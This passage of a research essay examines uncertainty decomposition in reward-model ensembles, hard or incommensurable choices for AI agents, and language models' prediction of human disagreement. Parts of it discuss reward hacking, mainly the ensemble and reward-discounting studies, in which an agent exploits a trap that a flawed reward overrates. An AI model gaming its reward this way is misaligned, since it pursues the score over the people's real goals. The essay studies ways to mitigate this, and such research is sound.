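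This suggests an attractive way to tell unfamiliar choices from contested ones. Novelty should show up as epistemic uncertainty and human disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. If a system could measure both, it could sort the four earlier examples:

| Choice | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Refunding the unopened kettle | Low | Low |
| Using the new alloy for a bridge bolt | High | Low |
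| Telling a dying relative how bad the outlook is | Low | High |
| Running a simulated copy of a dead person | High | High |

The result would then show which kind of help each choice needs.

### Two models and one question

The usual calculation needs an ensemble. Suppose two reward models each estimate the probability *p* that an annotator prefers answer A. The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain it is:

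*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the two predictions and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each prediction and average the results. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The rest is the epistemic part.

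In general notation, where *X* is the comparison, *Y* the vote and θ the weights of a model:

*H*(*Y* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; θ) + E[*H*(*Y* | *X*, θ)]

The last term is the average entropy of the individual models. The term *I*(*Y*; θ) is the mutual information between the vote and the weights, or how much we would learn about the vote by finding out which model is right.

| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
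|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, both models predict an even split, as they should for an old dispute if they learned from individual votes. In the second row, the models make nearly certain but opposite predictions, which suggests that the data didn't determine the prediction. The decomposition distinguishes the two rows, but a detector that used only the average prediction couldn't, because the average is 0.5 in both.

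The last row shows almost no uncertainty of either kind. The result would be the same if both models were wrong.

### What reward model ensembles measure

Many reward models that track uncertainty keep only the epistemic part. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several designs, explains the usual reasoning. It follows the Bradley-Terry formula in treating split votes as noise around one true reward for each answer, so all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the votes and none is in the reward.

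Other designs let the reward itself vary. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, for example, each model predicts a mean and a spread for its score, and the disagreement between several such models is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. So the same votes can imply some aleatoric uncertainty in the reward or none, depending on whether the developer assumed that the reward varies.

*RewardUQ* tests four designs:

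- 20 small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model
- eight sets of small adjustable weights, each spread through all the layers of the same language model
- one fine-tuned model, run 20 times with random parts of its final features switched off
- one linear scoring layer, with a bell curve over its possible weights

Each design gives an answer a reward *r* and an uncertainty *u*, which define a range from *r* − β*u* to *r* + β*u*. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two answers don't overlap. Suppose A has a reward of 2, B has a reward of 1, both have an uncertainty of 0.2, and β is 2. The ranges are 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the prediction that A is better counts as confident. But the Bradley-Terry formula turns those ranges into a probability between 55% and 86% that an annotator prefers A. The confident prediction is therefore that most annotators prefer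 A, and a large minority could still prefer B.

The linear design shows most clearly what the epistemic part leaves out. If *z* stands for an answer's features, its uncertainty is:

*u* = √(*z*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *z*)

Here *H* is a matrix built from the differences in features between the answers that annotators compared, plus a constant. The version in the tests gives every comparison the same weight, so the votes don't affect *H*. For example, with a single feature, 99 comparisons between answers that differ by 1, and a constant of 1, *H* is 100. An answer with a feature value of 1 then has an uncertainty of 0.1, whether the annotators voted 99 to 0 or 50 to 49.

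This supports half of the idea that uncertainty can be sorted into missing data and human disagreement. The formula, which resembles the Mahalanobis distance, measures a kind of novelty without mixing in disagreement, so it can't identify contested questions.

The researchers tuned the designs on about 62,000 comparisons and also trained them on two other collections, of 77,000 and 273,000. Their score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. In the simplest form of the score, a model that was confident in 40 of its 100 correct predictions and 2 of its 10 wrong ones would get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

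No design consistently performed best, and the choice of starting model mattered more. The designs with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They tested predictions against a single preferred answer for each comparison, so the results don't show whether any design can identify questions on which people disagree. They also didn't use the models to train a chatbot.

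### When the models agree on a mistake

An ensemble can only reveal an error if its members differ on it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members can make similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members had separate pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But if annotators tended to prefer long answers, every model trained on their votes will probably prefer them too.

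Newer work hasn't removed this problem. In *RewardUQ*, as models grew, the rate of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. Its design with 20 scoring networks penalizes each network for moving away from its own random starting point, which preserves some variety. But all 20 receive the same features from the same frozen model, so none can use a distinction that those features leave out, as happened with the coin in CoinRun.

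Two networks may also differ because of their random starting weights while both follow the majority of annotators, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect a range of moral views. Unlike DivDis, most ensembles of reward models don't train their members to make independent predictions.

### Penalising both kinds of doubt

Some systems use the split to change what an agent does. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with both kinds of uncertainty:

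*J* = μ ÷ (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average value that an ensemble predicts, σ_m is the disagreement within the ensemble, and σ_h is the disagreement among annotators. λ, α and β set how much each disagreement counts. If λ is 2 and α and β are both 0.5, an action with a value of 4, a model disagreement of 1 and a human disagreement of 3 scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. An action with a value of 2 and both disagreements at 0.2 scores 2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43, so the agent chooses the second action even though its predicted value is lower.

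The main experiment used a grid in which the agent could walk to a goal worth 10 or exploit a trap. The trap appeared to pay 4 but was harmful according to a true reward that the agent never received. Singha removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of uncertainty but doesn't use them | 13.5 |
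| Penalises human disagreement only | 9 |
| Penalises model disagreement only | 4 |
| Penalises both | 0 |

On a larger grid with three traps, the full method cut visits by 93.6% compared with a standard learner. Singha reports 274 visits for the method in that comparison but 10 in another on a grid of the same size, so the percentage is more informative than the counts. In the smaller test, the agent's true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, still well short of the goal's value of 10.

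The annotators were three simple programs. One gave stable rewards close to the true values, one consistently rewarded the trap too highly, and one gave the trap random rewards. So they disagreed about the trap by design. The results show that an agent can use disagreement to avoid a bad state when annotators disagree about that state, but not that disagreement and bad states usually coincide.

When the estimated value is negative, the formula also makes a harmful action score higher if people disagree about it. An action with a value of −10 and a divisor of 5 scores −2, which beats an undisputed action with a value of −3. Singha proves that the score falls as uncertainty rises, but only for positive values.

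More importantly for a system that should ask, the formula adds the two uncertainties together before using them. The agent therefore avoids the new alloy and the disputed bedside decision in the same way, although the alloy needs testing and the bedside decision needs a person's judgment. Saying nothing to the patient also favors the family's side.

### How much do a person's values explain?

The same arithmetic works with people in place of models. Suppose half of all annotators would each tell the patient with 99% probability, and the other half with 1% probability. A model that isn't given an annotator's group should predict 50%, and its 1 bit of uncertainty is all aleatoric. If we add the annotator's group to the model's input, only 0.08 bits remain, because the other 0.92 bits were uncertainty about which group was answering.

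*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much uncertainty disappears in this way. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a list of values that might explain them. A second model used the list to predict the person's other ratings. For example, when asked about refusing a vaccine, the second model gave a 92% probability to "moral" for someone who strongly believed in individual liberty, and 94% to "immoral" for someone who put the collective good first.

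They call the uncertainty that the list removes "value-epistemic" and the rest aleatoric. A conflict of values therefore counts as epistemic here, although it would count as aleatoric if uncertainty were sorted into missing data and human disagreement.

The value-related share is the drop in prediction error divided by the error of a model that is told nothing about the rater. (The error is the average surprise at the actual rating, which estimates its entropy.) Their results on the four largest collections give these shares, along with the shares for two other kinds of information:

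| Ratings | List of values | Demographics | The person's own earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in the US | 12% | 13% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 11% | Under 1% | 14% |
| Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 11% | Under 1% | 16% |
| Moral judgments | 34% | – | 36% |

The 34% figure is the least relevant to human disagreement, because the "raters" in that collection are values, rights and duties, such as a right to privacy, rather than people. In the other three collections, knowing someone's values removed only about a ninth of the uncertainty about their ratings. Sorensen and colleagues also report that the lists preserve over 70% of the useful information in a person's earlier ratings, not 70% of the variation between people.

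The other eight-ninths isn't necessarily noise, because the measured value-related share depends on how well the language model describes people's values. When smaller models wrote the lists for the toxicity ratings, the predictions were worse than with no information at all, which would put the share at about −2% or −6%, even though the people's values were the same. With newer models, the measured share would probably be larger.

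The share also rose when Sorensen and colleagues sorted the toxicity raters into groups and gave everyone in a group the same list. With eight groups it reached 15%, higher than with individual lists. With only two groups, it was 10%. The lists for those two groups differed mainly in how readily someone would call a conversation toxic, which may reflect how people use the word "toxic" as much as what they value. The toxicity groups cut across age, race, gender and country, while groups based on the opinion survey largely matched political ideology.

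These averages can hide the individual questions that a system needs to find. The researchers also used 100 lists at a time to simulate a population and predict how often two raters would agree on an item. The predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in actual agreement, partly because actual agreement was itself a rough estimate based on only about five raters per item.

### Unclear cases and divided groups

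Annotators can also report their own uncertainty. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, had each person mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single rating. A wide range suggests that the case is unclear to that person, while narrow ranges at different points on the scale suggest that people disagree.

The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. For disagreement, they take the share of one person's range that lies inside another's and subtract the overlap expected by chance, which equals the width of the other range. They add this up over the other annotators, average the totals and reverse the sign. With two annotators and a scale from 0 to 1, this gives:

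| Ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Both 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If two ranges don't overlap, the disagreement score equals their average width, however far apart they are. Two people at opposite ends of the scale with ranges only 0.01 wide would score 0.01, which is less than the pair in the last row. The measure therefore understates disputes between people who are each certain, as many are about abortion.

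Chen and Zhang used the scores to choose a remedy. Unclear cases got more context, and disputed cases went to small groups who discussed them and wrote a guideline. They tested this on ratings of the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 online comments. The context for a word pair was a sentence using each word, and the context for a comment was the comment it replied to. New annotators then rated the items again with either the context or the guidelines.

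| Remedy and what it changed | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Context: ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines: disagreement on the most disputed tenth | −22.2% | −11.2% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five, and items chosen for their extreme scores tend to look less extreme when measured again. But the other remedy produced no significant reduction in the same items, which suggests that this tendency isn't the whole explanation.

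Using the wrong remedy could increase ambiguity or disagreement. Guidelines made the most disputed word pairs significantly more ambiguous. Providing context for every item slightly raised average disagreement in both tasks, though not significantly by the researchers' standard. In a simulation that applied each remedy only to the tenth of items that seemed to need it, average disagreement fell in both tasks, but again not significantly. The evidence that the two problems need different remedies is therefore stronger than the evidence that sorting them this way improves the overall result.

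More information can also reveal uncertainty that people had overlooked. "Bank" and "money" became harder to compare after annotators read a sentence about someone sitting on the bank of a river. Chen and Zhang reasonably consider this an improvement.

One of the guidelines was "Antonyms (light/dark, good/evil) are similar." It settles how to use the vague word "similar", and it works because the choice matters little. A guideline for the dying patient, such as "follow the patient's wishes", could also make annotators give the same label. But annotators who think the family should decide may still think so, and their disagreement would no longer show in the labels.

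### Questions with too few answers

A model can learn how people split on a question only from several people's answers to it or to very similar questions. A few answers can easily fail to show a dispute. If 54% of people hold one view and 46% the other, roughly the split among the Jeddah patients who took a side, three annotators will all agree about a quarter of the time. If the split is 80 to 20, five annotators will all agree about a third of the time.

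A new question may have no human answers yet. Suppose nobody has judged whether to run a simulated copy of a dead person. One model in an ensemble might predict 0.99 and another 0.01, as in the second row of the first calculation. The epistemic part is correctly high, but the aleatoric part is only 0.08 bits because it is the average entropy of two confident predictions. The question then looks the same as the one about the bridge bolt, which is new but undisputed.

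One annotator's answer could make the situation worse. If all the models fit that label closely, they might all predict 0.99, and the choice would look as settled as the kettle refund.

A designer can avoid part of this problem by checking epistemic uncertainty first. When it is high, the aleatoric figure is a guess and shouldn't count as evidence that people agree. When it is low, the aleatoric figure is more reliable, but only if the models learned from individual votes and don't share an error. This rule would keep the system from treating the simulated copy as undisputed, but the system would still have to ask several people to tell that case from the bolt.

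### Careless answers and real conflict

Even with plenty of votes, an 80 to 20 split has 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty whether it comes from a lasting dispute or from careless answers. Information about the raters can help distinguish the two, because knowing a person's values should make her votes easier to predict if there are two lasting camps, but not if the votes are careless.

The test is more convincing when it succeeds than when it fails. Sorensen and colleagues suggest looking for raters whom no list of values fits well, and note that these raters may be giving low-quality or random answers. But they may also hold views that the method can't describe. Someone from a small religious community might be mistaken for a careless rater if the model was trained on few people like her. A developer who removed such raters to clean up the data would then remove a minority's opinion. Asking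 the same people again, as Saravanan and colleagues propose, is a better check.

### What counts as irreducible

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Suppose half the patients in a hospital have written that they want to know everything, and the other half that the doctor should speak only to their daughter. Every annotator reads the notes and follows them, so they agree on every case. If the developers then leave the notes out of the training data, the model should give each patient a 50% chance of wanting to know everything. The decomposition then gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, the same as if the annotators had been evenly split on every case.

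Another million cases without notes wouldn't reduce that figure, but adding the notes would remove all of it. Uncertainty caused by missing data has been counted as human disagreement. Chen and Zhang mention a general form of this criticism, which is that seemingly irreducible uncertainty may turn out to have causes nobody had discovered.

The opposite mistake comes from giving the model too much information about the annotators. If its input identifies who is answering and it has learned each person's views, it can predict every vote, and the aleatoric part of its uncertainty falls towards zero even though the question is as contested as before.

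To find contested questions, a designer should therefore start by giving the model every relevant fact about the case and nothing about the annotator. If the model's predictions are still divided, the designer can add information about the annotators and measure how much the uncertainty falls. A large drop points to a lasting disagreement between people. The patient's religion should be included from the start because it may affect what would be good for her, while the annotator's religion belongs in the second step.

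## Can a system that maximises a score recognise a hard choice?

A person can know every relevant fact, face no disagreement, and still be unable to say which of two options is better. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Kangyu Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the choice would have stayed hard even if the student could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much his mother would suffer. A slightly larger contribution wouldn't have settled the choice, so by the small improvement test the options weren't equally good.

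Wang claims that current AI agents can't tell a hard choice apart from a tie or a clear preference, and that even if they could, they couldn't resolve the choice by thinking it over until they preferred one option.

### What a single score leaves out

A self-driving car's planner typically scores each possible path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights through testing, and Wang notes that nobody claims the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk.

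A system that compares options only by their scores can find that one option is better than, worse than or equal to another, but not that the two are incommensurable, which would be a fourth result.

A designer might try to add the fourth finding by treating any two options with close scores as a hard choice. Suppose lemon sorbet and apple pie both score 10, whipped cream adds 0.2 to the pie, and "close" means within 0.5. The system correctly classes the sorbet and the pie with cream as a hard choice. But it also classes the pie with cream and the plain pie as a hard choice, although the pie with cream is clearly better. Reducing the margin to below 0.2 would fix that error, but the system would then miss the hard choice between the sorbet and the pie with cream.

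### Which livers should travel?

Another standard method, Pareto optimisation, keeps the objectives separate. It discards an option if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. Wang's example is a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers over a wider area gives very sick patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organs at risk. The researchers used US transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies, and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access, travel distances and how ill the recipients were under each one. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

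Some invented numbers show what the method can't do. The regional gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served regions.

| Policy | Deaths a year | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 |
| B | 1,010 | 12 |
| C | 1,600 | 11 |
| D | 1,020 | 20 |

Policy D drops out because A has fewer deaths and the same gap. The other three remain, although hardly anyone would accept 590 more deaths to narrow the gap from B's level to C's. The choice between A and B may well be hard. But someone who thought that narrowing the gap by one point was worth exactly 1.25 deaths would consider A and B equally good, and the same three policies would remain.

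Pareto optimisation is only meant to remove bad options, so it isn't a fault that the method leaves clear preferences, ties and hard choices mixed together. Wang argues that no later step in the usual process separates them either.

### Several scores instead of one

Wang's remedy is based on an idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. An agent could contain several scoring models, each with a different permissible set of weights, and would count as having a preference only when all the models ranked the options the same way.

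Suppose any exchange rate from 0.5 to 2 deaths per point of regional gap is permissible. Each model computes deaths + rate × gap, and lower totals are better.

| Comparison | Totals at rate 0.5 | Totals at rate 2 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,010 and 1,016 | 1,040 and 1,034 | Hard choice |
| B and C | 1,016 and 1,605.5 | 1,034 and 1,622 | B is better |
| A with one death fewer, and B | 1,009 and 1,016 | 1,039 and 1,034 | Still a hard choice |
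| A with one death fewer, and A | 1,009 and 1,010 | 1,039 and 1,040 | The improved A is better |

The last two rows are the pattern that a single score with a margin couldn't produce.

Wang offers this as a conceptual sketch and doesn't test whether engineers could build it. The mathematics behind it is well established, though. Dubra, Maacheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, studied preferences that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness, the requirement that any two options be ranked or tied. They proved that, under mild conditions on the possible outcomes, a set *U* of utility functions can represent such preferences:

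*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E_p[*u*] ≥ E_q[*u*] for every *u* in *U*

Here *p* and *q* are gambles, and E_p[*u*] is the expected value of *p* according to *u*. If some functions favour *p* and others favour *q*, the preferences don't rank the two gambles. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) surveys this and other methods, including one that gives an option an interval of utilities instead of a single number.

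This undercuts Wang's broadest claim, that an agent designed as an optimiser can't find options incommensurable. Every model in the proposed remedy is an optimiser with a single score. The limit comes from merging all the objectives into one score before comparing the options.

A problem with this remedy is that somebody has to choose the range of weights, and that choice determines which cases the system flags. If the permissible rates ran only from 0.5 to 1, every model would prefer A to B, and the system wouldn't flag the choice as hard. Ordinary ensembles of reward models don't supply the range, because their members don't necessarily differ over values.

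A split among the models can also mean different things. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the set as a person's doubts about her own future tastes, but mentions that it can also represent several agents deciding together. Wang instead means a set of weights that are all permissible, with no correct one to discover. The calculation is identical in all three cases, so the system's designer has to know where the weights came from to interpret a split.

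Risk causes a stranger difficulty. Take the earlier choice between charities, where an hour of art classes is worth anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 nights of shelter. A coin toss will pay for either 20 nights or 100 hours. A safe option pays for 11 nights and 55 hours, which is 10% more than the average result of the toss at every exchange rate. The system would therefore choose the safe option over the toss without asking anyone. Yet it would classify the choice between the safe option and 20 nights as hard, and likewise for 100 hours. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) examines a principle that rules out this combination, which is that one gamble is preferable to another only if some possible result of the first is preferable to some possible result of the second. Anyone who accepts the principle has to give up part of the standard theory that Dubra and colleagues kept.

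### Torn or merely indifferent

A rule that requires unanimity will also flag trivial choices. If a fifth policy had one more death than A and a gap one point smaller, the models would not all rank the two in the same order, though few policymakers would want to discuss the difference.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, handle this by recording how much there is to be said on each side. Their model describes one person with several priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting family. It adds up the weighted evidence for the first option (*s*⁺) and for the second (*s*⁻) separately, and then computes:

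- the total, *r* = *s*⁺ + *s*⁻
- the difference, κ = *s*⁺ − *s*⁻

If *r* is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If *r* reaches the threshold but κ is small relative to *r*, she is in conflict. Otherwise she has a preference. The examples below use invented scores, a threshold of 0.1 for *r*, and a rule that κ must be at least 20% of *r* for a preference.

| Choice | *s*⁺ | *s*⁻ | *r* | κ | State |
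|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a dying patient, or stay silent | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.02 | Conflict |
| Buy the blue kettle, or the grey one | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Indifference |
| Refund the unopened kettle, or refuse | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.48 | Preference |

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the options' scores, so it would predict the same near-even split for the first two choices. Flanigan and Si prove that such models are a special case of their own model in which conflict and indifference don't affect people's answers.

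Wang worries that training data doesn't show how a person reached a choice. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked at random, or may have found the choice hard and talked herself into a preference, but her vote is the same in each case. Wang doubts that an extra "incommensurable" button would help, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from uncertainty or indifference. But in Flanigan and Si's simulations, even a general "I can't decide" answer, which mixed conflict with indifference, substantially reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's preferences. The reduction may be smaller for real people, because the simulated people had stable priorities about features that the learner already knew. Still, a rough report of indecision seems better than a forced vote. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,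 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and calls the current procedure "flawed from the start" because it makes people state a preference every time.

### When a language model says that a choice is hard

A language model can give a thoughtful account of why the choice facing Sartre's student was hard. Wang argues that when it does, it is playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text. For example, a model may recommend Lisbon for the seafood, but eating seafood is not one of its objectives. Wang thinks training a model on written principles doesn't change this, because developers have already settled the trade-offs between principles by building them into a single training score.

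Studies of models' choices often assume what is in dispute. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), for example, measures completeness by the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model that chose between Lisbon and Barcelona at random would score perfectly.

However, a model may not need to truly deliberate to recognise when it should stop and ask. Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn from labelled examples which choices people find incommensurable. The objections to this are practical. Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals which choices these are, and the few experts who could label them wouldn't represent everyone. Maximising a score is not itself an obstacle, because developers could give the highest training reward to the answer "this is a hard choice, so ask a person" whenever that answer is right, so that the score ranks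 the possible answers rather than the two cities.

Current models don't seem to have learned to recognise hard choices well. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found that leading models systematically failed to tell preference problems with a determinate answer from those without one. Their undetermined problems lacked either necessary information or any solution, so they tested a related skill rather than the same one. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) used ten scenarios that set two values against each other. Where frontier models sided with the human majority, they chose the majority's value 87–99% of the time, while 52–74% of people chose it.

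### Running the small improvement test on a machine

The test used on desserts also works on a system's outputs. Testers can have a system compare A with B, an improved A with the original A, and the improved A with B. They should repeat each comparison many times and in both orders, in case the system favours whichever option comes first.

Suppose the system chooses A over B 50% of the time, an improved version of A over A 99% of the time, and the improved A over B 52% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry score per option can't produce these figures. The 99% implies that the improved A scores ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.6 higher than A, and the 50% implies that A and B score the same. The improved A should therefore also beat B 99% of the time.

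So the result would rule out one common kind of scoring, but it wouldn't show that the system recognises hard choices. The improved A and the original may differ by a single line, which makes them unusually easy to compare. Ignorance can also produce the same figures. A model with poor data on two drugs might stay near 50% when asked which cures more patients, even after one is slightly improved, although that question has an answer. For this reason, Wang argues that choices alone can't distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty.

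The test is better used to measure how large an improvement must be before the system becomes decisive. In the liver example, the models don't all prefer A until it prevents more than six further deaths. If informed people remained torn until the figure reached 50, the system would stop asking too early, regardless of how it works internally.

### A hard limit, or a fourth answer?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier used Chang's idea that options can be on a par to reach a more sweeping conclusion, that there are choices AI can't and shouldn't resolve. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. If two options are on a par, no such number describes how they compare. Observing people's choices doesn't reveal one either. When Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet,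 the standard model infers that she considers the pie at least as good, and predicts that she will also choose pie with cream over sorbet. If the desserts are on a par, neither the inference nor the prediction is reliable.

Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job candidates and is supposed to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness. One requires the program to recommend equal shares of the *qualified* men and women, and another equal shares of *all* the men and women who apply. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that several attractive fairness conditions can't, in general, all hold at once. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par, and that only people can therefore commit to one.

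That inference is too quick, because two definitions can be incompatible even if one is better, and people who argue about fairness are often each sure of a different answer. The step from "no single number" to "no AI" also fails if a set of scores can represent the comparison. Goodman's claim that people should be the ones to commit doesn't depend on either step, and it is the more persuasive part of the paper.

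Chang treats the same gap as a reason to redesign machines so that they stop and ask. Her argument depends on when it is acceptable to toss a coin. She holds that nothing in how the options relate forbids a toss when uncertainty makes them like two black boxes, when they can't be compared, or when they fall under a vague term that anyone may make more precise. In a hard choice, she argues, how the options relate always forbids one. Her claim about uncertainty seems to require total ignorance, since a doctor who can order a test, or who knows that one drug is probably better, shouldn't toss a coin.

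Chang now leads a project to build such systems. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year effort with simplified "toy" models. In its recruitment example, the system flags two candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. The committee's answer settles that appointment and changes how the algorithm treats later candidates. This could spare the committee from answering the same question many times, but it also lets one decision, perhaps a hurried one, settle later cases that the committee would have found hard.

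Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that current systems miss hard choices, but has several complaints about how they argue:

- Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, and Goodman, writing before ChatGPT, covers only two kinds of machine learning.
- Neither explains why a machine must recognise hard choices, when people have long relied on ordinary software that can't.
- Both define hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, and no machine responds to reasons.
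- Neither offers a constructive proposal.

The Oxford project partly answers the last complaint. The complaint about reasons is weaker than it looks, because a flag only has to be right about how the options compare for the people affected. The comparison with ordinary software is a stronger objection, but Wang replies that AI agents are more general and less closely supervised, so the same inability to recognise hard choices matters more.

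### After the flag goes up

Flagging a hard choice doesn't resolve it. For Wang, resolving it means forming a preference by deliberating. The student might have done this by becoming someone who put the fight first. A coin toss or a fixed set of weights produces an action but leaves the choice as hard as it was. Some systems can adjust their own reward functions, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes.

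Wang is unsure whether anyone should want machines to settle hard choices themselves. A system that could revise its objectives to do so might also revise them in ways nobody wanted, and people may wish to keep some trade-offs for themselves. But a system can't always ask, and a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. Wang also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, which Chang's view forbids. If that's right, recognising a hard choice isn't enough to justify an interruption, and a system also needs some measure of what is at stake.

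Many of the hardest choices come up before the system runs. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that developers make these choices when they decide what the system is for, which features it can represent, what it optimises and who oversees it. They link three common responses to three theories of vagueness. Developers who think there is a hidden right answer try to learn it from people's preferences. Critics who think no single scheme can capture values tend to reject the system altogether. Others think a word like "fair" means whatever a community agrees it means, and look for measures of equitable outcomes. Dobbe and colleagues consider each response incomplete, and want the people affected to have ways to dissent throughout development.

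They also extend parity from one person's options to disputes between groups with different interests and unequal power. This stretches the idea, because each group may be certain that its own option is better. But their point about timing applies to the liver policies. If the developers had recorded only deaths, A would have beaten B outright, and no ensemble would have flagged the choice, however wide its range of weights.

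## Can language models predict which choices people would dispute?

To flag a dispute, an ensemble must be given the right range of weights, and a reward model that learns a spread of scores needs votes on similar cases. A language model might need neither, because it may already have learned a good deal about what people disagree on from the opinion polls, court rulings and decades of arguments on internet forums in its training text.

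Using that information takes three abilities, and a model can have any one of them without the others. Suppose a language model is helping the Jeddah physician whose patient's family has asked for silence. It could predict what percentage of people would side with the family. It could say that the question is contested, which doesn't require knowing the percentages. And it could act accordingly, by asking someone before it drafts a letter to the patient.

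### Answering like people and estimating their answers

Early studies, mostly from 2023, tested which side models took on contentious issues and found large gaps between their answers and American public opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) criticises much of the earlier work for comparing models only with the majority view and for using artificial dilemmas.

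One study used 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, the researchers asked each of ten models for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the share of the model's verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of people's. The GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and by 34 points where people split about evenly. Choosing each verdict by coin toss would have nearly matched the human split in those cases. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

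But repeatedly asking a model for its own verdict may be a poor way to find out what it has learned about other people's verdicts. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish emulation, where a model answers as one respondent after another, from estimation, where it directly states the percentage of respondents giving each answer. They tested both on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, using three pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to be a helpful assistant.

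The error in the table is the share of predicted answers that would have to change to match people's actual answers. If people split 60/40 and a model predicts 80/20, the error is 0.2. Predicting an equal share for every option gives an average error of 0.271.

| Model | Error when estimating | Error when emulating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
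| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |

Post-training made the models' own answers much more alike, and sampling them with more randomness didn't fix this. But post-training improved the estimates in two of the three pairs. So whether it makes predicted opinion more uniform depends on how the prediction is obtained. Post-training combines several kinds of training, so the study can't show how much of the effect comes from training on preferences.

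A designer who wants to know whether people would disagree should therefore ask the model for the percentages. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in 120 settings. In 95% of them, stated percentages were better at showing which examples annotators disagreed about.

### Predictions get worse as people disagree more

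The broadest test so far is Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, which covers 45 models and 20 collections of human answers, including moral dilemmas, economic games and opinion surveys. In its simplest form, the score is:

score = 100 × (1 − error of the prediction ÷ error of guessing equal shares)

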